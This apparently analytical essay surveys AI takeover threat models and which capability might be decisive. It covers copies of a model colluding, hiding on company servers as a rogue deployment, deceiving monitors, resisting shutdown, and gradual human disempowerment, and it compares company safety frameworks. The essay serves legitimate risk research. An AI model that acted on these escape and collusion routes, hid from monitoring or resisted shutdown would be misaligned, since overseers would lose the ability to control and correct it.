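His own figures suggest that a government could sacrifice less growth by reserving a few essential jobs for people, such as operating the grid connections of data centres. If an economy can grow twentyfold while people still do a twentieth of the work, this would slow growth little at first. These workers would need to be able to tell when an AI was out of control and be willing to cut its power. The government would also have to stop companies from quietly training machines to replace these workers, which would get harder as human labour became the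 main thing slowing the companies' rivals down.

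## The view that no single capability is decisive

None of the five candidates would give an AI system lasting power without help from the others. A weapon needs someone to build it, and an automated researcher needs some way to resist being switched off. Some researchers conclude, for different reasons, that it is a mistake to look for one decisive capability. One argument is that AI systems of ordinary human ability could take control through sheer numbers. Another is that several abilities would have to work together, so none matters much alone. A third is that people will hand over power voluntarily, in which case an AI would hardly need special abilities.

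### Karnofsky's calculation

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could defeat humanity through their numbers. He imagined systems that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, but nothing more. He assumed they would cooperate against humanity and left the reasons for later essays. He compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

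He took his figures from an earlier report by Cotra and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Training the first such system would take 10^30 operations, and running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds. That is about 300 million years, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each.

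This would be about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky thought the copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on it, perhaps billions.

The calculation is now mainly of historical interest because its inputs have changed so much. Kaplan gives a figure of under 10^26 operations for most of the 2026 Claude models. With that figure, Karnofsky's method yields at most about 32,000 copies running for a year, roughly ten thousand times fewer than in the original calculation.

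But the computing power used to train one model is no longer a good guide to how many copies a company could run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. By the end of 2025 it was equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. About half of the computing power OpenAI used that year went to running models for customers, and the rest to research and training.

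Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimates that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so GPT-5's output would be equivalent to that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed far more than 240,000 tokens to do a day's worth of software tasks, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combines the two methods into an estimate of 7 million "digital workers".

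AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company could use 6 per cent of its computing power to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed.

| Calculation | Number of copies |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's original, with 10^30 operations for training | 300 million for a year |
| The same method with 10^26 operations | 32,000 for a year |
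| OpenAI's hardware for running models in 2025, at Karnofsky's cost per copy | 1.2 million |
| The same hardware, by Epoch AI's method | 7 million (90% interval: 400,000 to about 300 million) |
| AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2027 | 1 million, each 50 times as fast as a person |

Epoch AI's figure counts workers that could do only the tasks AI could already do, whereas Karnofsky's counts workers that could do any remote job. If a model loses track of long projects, its copies will tend to as well, so running a million of them would not make up for that weakness.

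The number of copies a company can run also depends on how much computing power each one needs. Developers now improve models partly by letting them use more computing power on each task. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if each copy needs 100 times as much, a company can run only a hundredth as many. The first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers time to study them before they spread.

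This is reassuring only if it lasts, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that AI was already cheap at the tasks it could do. An hour's worth of debugging cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Ord also describes how developers can train a new model to immediately give the answers that an older one reached only after long thinking. Repeating this could drive rapid self-improvement and make capable copies cheap again.

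Seven million workers would be a tiny fraction of the world's workforce, but about 700 times as many people as the leading AI companies employ. Numbers alone therefore seem likely to matter in AI research well before they matter in a contest with all of humanity.

### Whether the copies would cooperate

People often object that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this fails if the systems have more in common with each other than with their owners. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humanity.

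In 2022 there was little evidence for or against the assumption that AI systems would cooperate with each other. The cooperation among agents in the Hugging Face attack makes it more plausible. But those agents were taking similar tests at one company, and all were trying to pass. Systems with different developers, owners and instructions would have less reason to cooperate and fewer ways to communicate unnoticed. Copies of the same model might need little communication, since they could reach the same decision separately.

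The AIs would also need somewhere to run that people could not shut down, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies could rent the servers, so that everything officially belonged to people, or the AIs could hide on a company's own machines, as in a rogue deployment. Once the AIs had enough allies and weapons, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today.

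Keeping the number of AIs small would not necessarily prevent this. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world where human-level AI exists but people run few copies as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An escaped system in that world would have a great deal of spare hardware to use.

On this view, testing a single copy of a model reveals little, because the danger comes from how many copies there are and what they do together. Governments would do better to track how many copies companies run, what each costs and whether they can contact one another. Outsiders can already estimate how much hardware companies have, though only roughly. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

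Researchers can also study groups of weaker agents, as investigators did after the Hugging Face attack, but Karnofsky warns that a group's behaviour may change when it has a real chance of winning. Similarly, people mostly avoid doomed attacks on a government but quickly join a revolution once they see an opportunity. Scattered incidents might therefore be the only warning, and he doubts they would make the world stop using AI.

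### Several abilities working together

Bengio and colleagues expect that loss of control would require an AI to combine several abilities, using them in sequence over long periods in real-world environments. The AI might have to deceive its monitors, carry out a plan for months and resist attempts to shut it down.

Needing several abilities at once can make a takeover much less likely to succeed. Suppose, as a toy example, that it requires four abilities and each works 80 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all four work is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

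| Reliability of the four abilities | Chance that all four work |
|---|---|
| All at 80% | 41% |
| One at 100%, three at 80% | 51% |
| All at 95% | 81% |
| Three at 95%, one at 30% | 26% |

Perfecting one ability raises the chance by only 10 percentage points, while improving all four to 95 per cent roughly doubles it. Modest gains in all four can therefore matter more than a breakthrough in one. If all four improve together, it is also hard to say which was decisive.

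The last row supports the opposite view. When three abilities are already good and one is poor, nearly all the remaining gain comes from improving the poor one, so it makes sense to call that ability decisive. People who accept the same arithmetic can therefore disagree about whether one capability is decisive, depending on how uneven they expect AI systems' abilities to be.

The example assumes that the abilities fail independently, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Losing track of a long task, for instance, could ruin both the deception and the planning. The chance of success would be 80 per cent if the four abilities at 80 per cent always failed together, and 20 per cent if no two of them ever failed on the same occasion.

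Small differences in reliability matter even more when an AI has to keep going for a long time. An AI with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding detection each day would have a 37 per cent chance of remaining undetected for 100 days. With a 99.9 per cent chance each day, it would have a 90 per cent chance.

Needing several capabilities makes any particular plan less likely to succeed, but an AI might have several plans. Sotala argues in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that people have to block every route to power because any one of them could be enough. If five independent routes each had a 10 per cent chance of working, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one worked. In practice, the routes may not be independent, because a failed attempt at one might alert people to the others.

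If no single capability is decisive, warning signs are hard to define. An evaluator who waited for a dramatic result on one test could miss several ordinary improvements that together made a system dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that even if experts agreed on thresholds, it would be hard to tell when a system had crossed them, because capabilities interact in ways nobody understands well. Testing whether a system can carry out a whole plan would help more than testing its skills separately, but a realistic test of a takeover would be expensive and possibly dangerous.

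Learning from earlier systems is more promising. If taking control requires many things to go right, unreliable systems should fail often before one succeeds, and people can study the failures. This works only if those systems try, and an AI that knew it was unreliable might wait for a better chance or for a more capable successor.

### Handing over power

Both arguments so far involve AI systems that act against people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control passively, even if no AI sought power and each system did what its users asked.

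Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Businesses need workers and customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. People can also vote or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think being needed does more to protect them.

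AI could remove the dependence on people one job at a time. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. An employer has to follow labour laws and pay social security contributions for a person but not for an AI. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which would give employers more reason to automate.

Governments would then collect more of their taxes from AI companies' profits and less from people's wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Automated police and soldiers would make it even easier for governments to ignore the public.

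The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state supported everyone who lost their job, people would have an income but would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. If the state protected culture from harmful AI content, it would gain more power over what people read and believe.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process, which it calls erosion of control. Once AI systems run a business at a speed people can't follow, the business needs more AI to supervise them. Eventually, switching the systems off would be like switching off the power grid. Armed forces face the same pressure, because a country that removed AI from its military would be at a disadvantage against one that kept it.

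Under this account, what an AI is allowed to do matters more than how capable it is. Ability still matters, since nobody gives important work to a system that does it badly. But the system only has to be good enough and cheap enough to replace people, which takes much less ability than what Bostrom called a superpower.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat gradual handover as the only danger, or the most urgent. They also warn about someone deliberately releasing a dangerous AI and about fully automated AI research, where they consider losing control "highly likely and the default" if developers proceed at full speed. If they are right about automated research, a gradual handover might not have time to finish.

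### Whether people could take it back

People may be able to take back what they give up by choice. A company can hire staff again, and a parliament can ban AI from the courts. This is a good reason to doubt that every step towards automation brings permanent loss of control closer.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the resistance it would provoke. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence leads to another, but say little about what would counteract these losses. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced. The displaced may be skilled professionals, better able to organise than earlier workers were. The screenwriters' union has already gone on strike, partly over AI. He also thinks Europe, China and the United States would take different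 paths, making a worldwide loss of influence less likely.

Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people would resist than that they would win. The Luddites destroyed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. He also describes how early choices can become hard to reverse, as happened with the width of railway tracks.

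Reversal would be especially hard for anyone acting alone. Any single company that restored human control would lose customers, even if the whole industry might be better off with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem among countries, since those that limited AI could fall behind those that did not. They therefore regard such limits as mostly temporary and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

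People may also lose the skills they would need to take over again. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of using it. The decline is small, and practice would presumably reverse it, but the loss would be more serious if a generation of doctors had never learned to work without AI.

Another objection is that if AI systems follow their owners' instructions, the owners are still in control. A small group of people might become very powerful, which would be bad but would not be loss of control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI systems would do too much work, too quickly, for anyone to supervise. This is plausible for the daily running of a company, but less convincing for a few large decisions, such as whether to go to war, which a government could choose to reserve for people. Owning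 the systems also might not protect the owners for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Noticing a gradual handover

People might hand over control to AI without any single event that made the loss clear. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore places much of the work of managing the risk outside AI development, in shaping how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

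Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and other capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money these systems spend unsupervised and what part they play in the security forces. Ordinary economic statistics could be misleading, because growth might be strong while people's influence declined.

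Anthropic has proposed measures of automated research and published its own figures for them, and it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor them. AI companies are a useful place to look for early signs because they are likely to hand over work to AI sooner than most employers.

A gradual handover would let people study each step before taking the next, but what they learned might encourage them to hand over too much. A system that does well usually gets more authority, and a misaligned system waiting for an opportunity would build up the same good record as a trustworthy one. Organisations could learn more by regularly switching their AI systems off for a day and seeing what their staff could still do. If a hospital or a tax office could no longer manage, it would find out while there was still time to retrain people.

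## Why researchers rank the candidates differently

Few researchers who worry about loss of control have published an explicit ranking. Most describe one route in detail and leave readers to infer their view of the others. The table lists the people who come closest to ranking each candidate first.

| Candidate | Closest to ranking it first | Assumed takeover route | What must fail | What the AI would still lack |
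|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Bostrom; Kokotajlo and colleagues | An AI builds successors with the other abilities, and its company puts them to work | The company's oversight of its own research | Power outside the company, until a successor gains some |
| Offensive cyber ability | Dubber and Lazar | An AI spreads or hides on computers, then threatens infrastructure | Detection, repairs and the means to disconnect machines | Protection for its hardware, and people to maintain it |
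| Superhuman persuasion | Altman, on timing only | Insiders give an AI access, or the public gives it authority | Colleagues' objections, and rules that require several people to agree | Followers who stay loyal while others argue back |
| Weapons design | Yudkowsky and Soares | An AI invents a weapon and gets people to make it unknowingly | Checks by suppliers and laboratories | Workers to run its power stations, unless the weapon can build replacements |
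| Robotics and self-sufficiency | Vermeer's team at RAND, for extinction only | People build an automated economy, and an AI takes control of it | Efforts to keep some essential jobs for people | Almost nothing |
| No single ability | Karnofsky; Kulveit and colleagues | Many copies act together, or people hand over power gradually | Limits on how many copies run and what they may decide | Whatever people have not yet handed over |

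Some of these positions are compatible. For example, Altman expected persuasion to arrive early, and Bostrom expected research skill to produce the other abilities. Researchers do disagree about what counts as losing control, which ability will arrive first, how quickly one ability will produce another, and how well people and institutions will resist.

### Four sources of disagreement

A stricter definition of losing control favours the later candidates. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more precise test than Bostrom's. An actor has a decisive advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. An AI could pass this test without killing or governing anyone. Secretly sabotaging every rival laboratory might be enough, which would make hacking a stronger candidate.

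Willingness to use a weapon matters because it can be decisive for one actor and useless to another. In Pimpale's example, a terrorist group might accept a disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity, but a democracy would not. Neither would an AI that still needed human workers.

Rankings by arrival date depend on how hard a test each capability has to pass. People call AI persuasion superhuman when a model beats the best individual debaters in a short conversation. They usually say AI research is automated only when models could replace a whole research staff. If persuasion had to pass an equally hard test, such as outdoing an entire political movement, superhuman persuasion might arrive much later.

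Pimpale expects the first decisive technology to be one that people already know about, because familiar technologies are generally easier to develop. An actor who feared being overtaken would also use the first adequate method instead of waiting for a better one. As a precedent, he cites H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before anyone built one. His argument is a reasonable one for ranking hacking and engineered disease above nanotechnology, but the precedent is weak because writers have also predicted many weapons that nobody built.

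How quickly one ability produces another affects both the order of the candidates and how far ahead one project can get. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, its owner might gain technologies that would otherwise be decades away. Pimpale thinks systems like today's language models would need months or years. Several projects could then advance together, with none far ahead. A slower pace also gives the earliest dangerous ability more time to have an effect before the others arrive.

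Researchers also disagree about how much resistance AI systems would meet, which is a question about security teams, voters and governments more than about AI. Someone who expects companies to tighten their security in time has a reason to rank hacking lower, even if they expect AI systems to become excellent hackers.

### A toy ranking with invented dates

A toy example with invented numbers shows how these disagreements change the ranking. In the example, each ability arrives in a particular year, and an AI then needs some time to turn it into lasting power.

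| Ability | Arrives | Years to turn it into power | Lasting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 2026 | 2 | 2028 |
| Hacking | 2027 | 2 | 2029 |
| Automated research | 2028 | 2 | 2030 |
| Weapons design | 2030 | 1 | 2031 |
| Self-sufficiency | 2036 | 0 | 2036 |

Three people could agree on every date in the table and still name three different candidates, depending on how much resistance they expect and what they count as loss of control. If nobody resists, persuasion is decisive, because it gives an AI lasting power in 2028. If people resist persuasion and hacking well enough that neither ever succeeds, automated research comes first, in 2030. If control counts as lost only when an AI could keep it without relying on people, self-sufficiency is decisive, and loss of control isn't possible before 2036.

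Even partial resistance can change the order. Delaying persuasion by three years and hacking by two would put automated research first. If people also delayed research by two years, persuasion, hacking and weapons design would tie for first in 2031. The delays would still be worthwhile because they would move the earliest date from 2028 to 2031.

People who rank research first would reject the table's assumption that the abilities are independent. If automated research still arrives in 2028 but makes self-sufficiency possible in 2031 instead of 2036, people could lose control in 2031 even under the strictest definition. Self-sufficiency would still be the last ability the AI needed, but automated research would have brought the date forward by five years. A government that watched only robot factories might start preparing too late.

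Small errors in the dates could also change the order. If the dates in the last column had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of three years, persuasion would come before hacking only about 59 per cent of the time, and before automated research about 68 per cent of the time. Real forecasts can differ by much more than three years. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

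### Company frameworks as rankings

AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when one appears. The companies have to choose which abilities to include, so the frameworks contain something close to a ranking. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

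| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the highest recommended security |
| Hacking | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | No separate threshold | Removed in 2025 | Added in 2025, still exploratory |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes, with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Running without people | No | Only autonomous replication, for further research | No |
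| Evading oversight | Threshold for misaligned systems with extensive access | For further research | Lower-level threshold for stealth and situational awareness |

Anthropic tracks automated AI research mainly because it could quickly bring on all the other threats. The company also says that the work probably suits current models and is easier to test than research in other fields. These two practical points are good reasons to test AI research first, but they do not show that it is the most dangerous capability.

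Anthropic would consider this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. It would also consider it crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, automation plausibly caused much of that increase, and further acceleration looked likely. If computing power and better algorithms normally multiplied a model's effective scale by nine in a year, doubling the pace would mean multiplying it by about 81 in the same time. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is close to the required doubling, though METR's range was wide.

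Another of Anthropic's thresholds fits Sotala's point that an AI system's position can substitute for skill. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, even if they are only moderately good at acting alone and deceiving people. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could influence its successors' training and tamper with evidence about their safety.

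Google's framework comes closest to ranking the abilities explicitly, because it recommends an industry-wide level of protection against theft for models with each ability. The levels follow RAND's scale, on which higher numbers mean protection against more capable thieves.

| Ability | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Harm would develop more slowly, and society can defend itself |
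| Hacking | 2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defence is difficult, but the people helped most are unlikely to be able to steal a model |
| AI research that substantially speeds up progress | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models |
| Fully automated AI research | 4 | A thief, or the AI itself, could soon reach abilities far beyond the others |

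Google ranks capabilities by how bad it would be if someone stole a model that had them. A weapons capability could therefore rank low because its likely users are poor at hacking, but that wouldn't reduce the danger if a misaligned AI tried to use it. Google's reasons for its rankings of hacking and manipulation are still relevant to loss of control, because they concern how well society can adapt. Google expects people to resist both abilities better than they could resist a rapidly improving AI.

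OpenAI gives hacking more prominence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that hacking is the only one of the company's main categories that triggers safeguards against misalignment. When a model reaches the "High" level in hacking, OpenAI requires these safeguards before using it internally on a large scale. When a model reaches "High" in AI research, OpenAI requires only security controls. OpenAI worries that a model able to act alone for long periods might break through the company's isolation and monitoring, making every other risk harder to track.

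Hacking was also the first ability to reach OpenAI's higher, "Critical" level, when the company designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at this level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August, before that designation, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while smaller runs continued, and said it would develop the framework further.

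This is fairly good evidence that dangerous hacking ability arrived before fully automated research, but the two thresholds may not be equally demanding. To reach the Critical level in AI research, a model would have to be a superhuman research scientist or sustain five times the 2024 rate of progress for several months.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added it

OpenAI used to track persuasion. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (April 2025) that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI explained that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm.

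OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To track an ability, OpenAI requires a plausible route to such harm, a way to measure the ability, and an outcome that people could not already produce with older tools. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because its effects can be slow, hard to measure and similar to those of ordinary propaganda. But a slow loss of control could still be permanent, so the criteria may exclude some of the cases that matter most here.

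Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument entirely unconvincing. He also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, and its response called the argument coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended putting persuasion back. The response is not much evidence, but it makes it harder to dismiss critics as having misunderstood OpenAI's argument.

Google, by contrast, added a manipulation category to its AI safety framework in September 2025. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* describes the category as covering models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios for *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that the company had developed new evaluations for this category, including some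 with human participants. Google still calls the research young and the threshold exploratory.

OpenAI and Google disagree less about persuasion than their decisions suggest. Both think society has an important role in defending itself against it. OpenAI treated this as a reason to deal with persuasion elsewhere, while Google tracks it but recommends only modest security.

OpenAI has since addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers loss of control. The company published it in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the older framework does, and includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage, and that monitoring models after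 release may work better than testing them beforehand. The older framework remains the foundation of how OpenAI manages the most serious risks, according to the company's announcement (2026).

### Karnofsky's tripwires

Companies had published their early thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to supply the missing reasoning. A tripwire is an ability that should trigger costly safeguards, and a delay in releasing or developing the model if the safeguards are not ready. He proposed six:

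- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately funded state develop far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- raising a moderately funded state's hacking ability to the level of the best intelligence services
- finding or exploiting valuable new software flaws dramatically faster
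- automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up

Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to be an ability that could plausibly lead to harm and would require safeguards that take a long time to prepare. He looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also wanted the ability to be testable and likely to appear fairly soon.

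He thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for hacking than for some of the other abilities. The worst attack of recent years, NotPetya in 2017, cost an estimated $10 billion, and defenders might also use AI to repair flaws. OpenAI's designation of Astra less than two years later suggests that the ability arrived quickly. It does not refute him, because it concerns what a model can do, and his doubt was about how much damage would follow.

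For automated research, he gave reasons beyond the damage it could do. The leading AI teams then had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and a model that could do their jobs might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. Even without an intelligence explosion, he thought this ability would be a useful early warning that AI could soon do other kinds of research, because companies have strong reasons to train models for AI research, its experiments give quick results, and it needs little physical work.

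Persuasion is also on the list partly as a warning sign. Researchers can measure the cost of changing one vote, and a large fall in that cost might mean that AI would soon be able to manipulate employees into bypassing safeguards. The experiments on petitions and donations make this connection less certain, because AI's effect on people's opinions did not reliably predict its effect on their actions.

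Karnofsky's list omits robotics, largely because he limited it to AI systems that act through computers, as a remote worker would, and looked for abilities that might emerge soon. Someone who asks what an AI would need to rule for decades would draw up a different list. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial interests in Anthropic and OpenAI.

### TakeOverBench's four scenarios

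TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI systems' progress towards takeover, shows how a route can look simpler because of how someone describes it. It takes its list of dangerous capabilities from Shevlane and colleagues and matches them to four takeover scenarios. Under its scheme, an AI needs seven capabilities to take over with weapons of mass destruction and six to take over through persuasion. Several AI systems that collude from powerful positions need three. An AI that takes over by improving itself needs only one, skill at AI development.

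Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an AI has an 80 per cent chance of having each ability a scenario requires, independent of the others. It would have all the abilities needed for the self-improvement scenario 80 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for collusion, 26 per cent for persuasion and 21 per cent for weapons. Automated research would appear to be by far the easiest route.

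But the other abilities are still necessary in the self-improvement scenario. TakeOverBench counts them as results of self-improvement there, while it counts them as requirements in the other scenarios. This is fair if self-improvement reliably and quickly produces the other abilities, but whether it does is one of the main things researchers disagree about.

The count also leaves out what people might do. An AI may need only one ability to start improving itself, but it also needs a company to keep supplying the chips. Similarly, collusion requires only three abilities because the scenario begins with AI systems that already hold powerful positions. If people have already given them control of armies and banks, the count omits most of the takeover.

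### The general case for resistance

Many objections to particular candidates depend on the difference between an AI's capability and its power. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw this distinction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, defining power as the ability to change one's surroundings. They think people can let AI become more capable while limiting its power, for example by restricting its access and keeping humans in charge of important decisions. They also expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work.

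Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), after a year of very rapid progress. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

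That gap matters for the ranking because an AI cannot easily check whether a plan to control a country for ten years will work. If the gap lasts, AI systems could become superhuman hackers and programmers long before they could manage a takeover. In that case, planning or political skill might be the decisive capability, though neither is among the five main candidates.

Other critics of takeover scenarios point to how long large projects take. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first designs to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. The number of scientific articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but progress has not obviously accelerated. More intelligence would help, but these critics doubt that a lack of it was the main thing slowing the work.

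They make a similar point about power over people. Governments can freeze an AI's money and could blockade any territory it seized. Vladimir Putin commands a large state with nuclear weapons but still has great difficulty imposing his will on his neighbours. An AI that relied on a human to speak for it would also depend on that person's loyalty.

People who take takeover more seriously reply that human projects are a poor guide to how fast a much more intelligent system could work. Someone who has mastered a video game can finish it far faster than a good player who is still learning it. A superintelligence might similarly need fewer failed attempts, and it could choose whichever dangerous technology required the least testing. They also point out that many people in history have ruled through someone else without holding any office. These replies make the critics' timetables less certain,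 but they don't show that an AI could avoid most of the delays.

Resistance also depends on people noticing what is happening. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training or test run in which models used tools. Afterwards it extended the monitoring, isolated its systems more thoroughly and aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. It estimated that monitoring now used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The episode supports both sides, since the company had left gaps in its defences but was willing to accept large costs and delays to close them.

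Rival governments could resist too. As Pimpale notes, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country that expected a rival to gain world domination through an AI project would have a strong reason to sabotage the project first. Data centres are easy targets, so this threat might hold back a race to automate AI research. The threat would be less effective if the research advanced in secret, or if a government underestimated a rival's progress.

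Resistance is therefore probably strongest against an AI that needs factories, armies or the support of millions of people, because so many others would have to cooperate or not object. It is weaker against an AI that works inside a company and already has permission to write code and train new models. If this is right, resistance lowers weapons, robotics and mass persuasion in the ranking more than it lowers automated research.

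### A study of why experts disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether careful discussion could narrow disagreements among 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The concerned group consisted of experts on AI and related subjects, and the sceptical group consisted mainly of "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

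The participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the study's estimate, learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points between the groups by only about one point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

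Anthropic and OpenAI now give autonomous replication less weight than they once did. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating it as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI moved it to a list for further research. Even if replication is a poor candidate for the decisive capability, finding out whether an AI can do it may help settle the disagreement, because an AI that could survive without permission would undermine one of the sceptics' reasons for confidence.

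The study did not ask which ability would make loss of control possible first, so it is only indirect evidence about the ranking. FAR.AI's small survey found that experts differed widely even when they compared only persuasion scenarios. If evidence arriving by 2030 would barely change people's minds about the overall risk, new test results alone may not settle the ranking either.

The groups were much closer when asked about a longer timescale and a broader range of harms. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30 per cent that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, compared with 40 per cent for the concerned group. Many of the sceptics may have expected the dangerous abilities to arrive later or to take longer to give AI power, which would leave people more time to respond.
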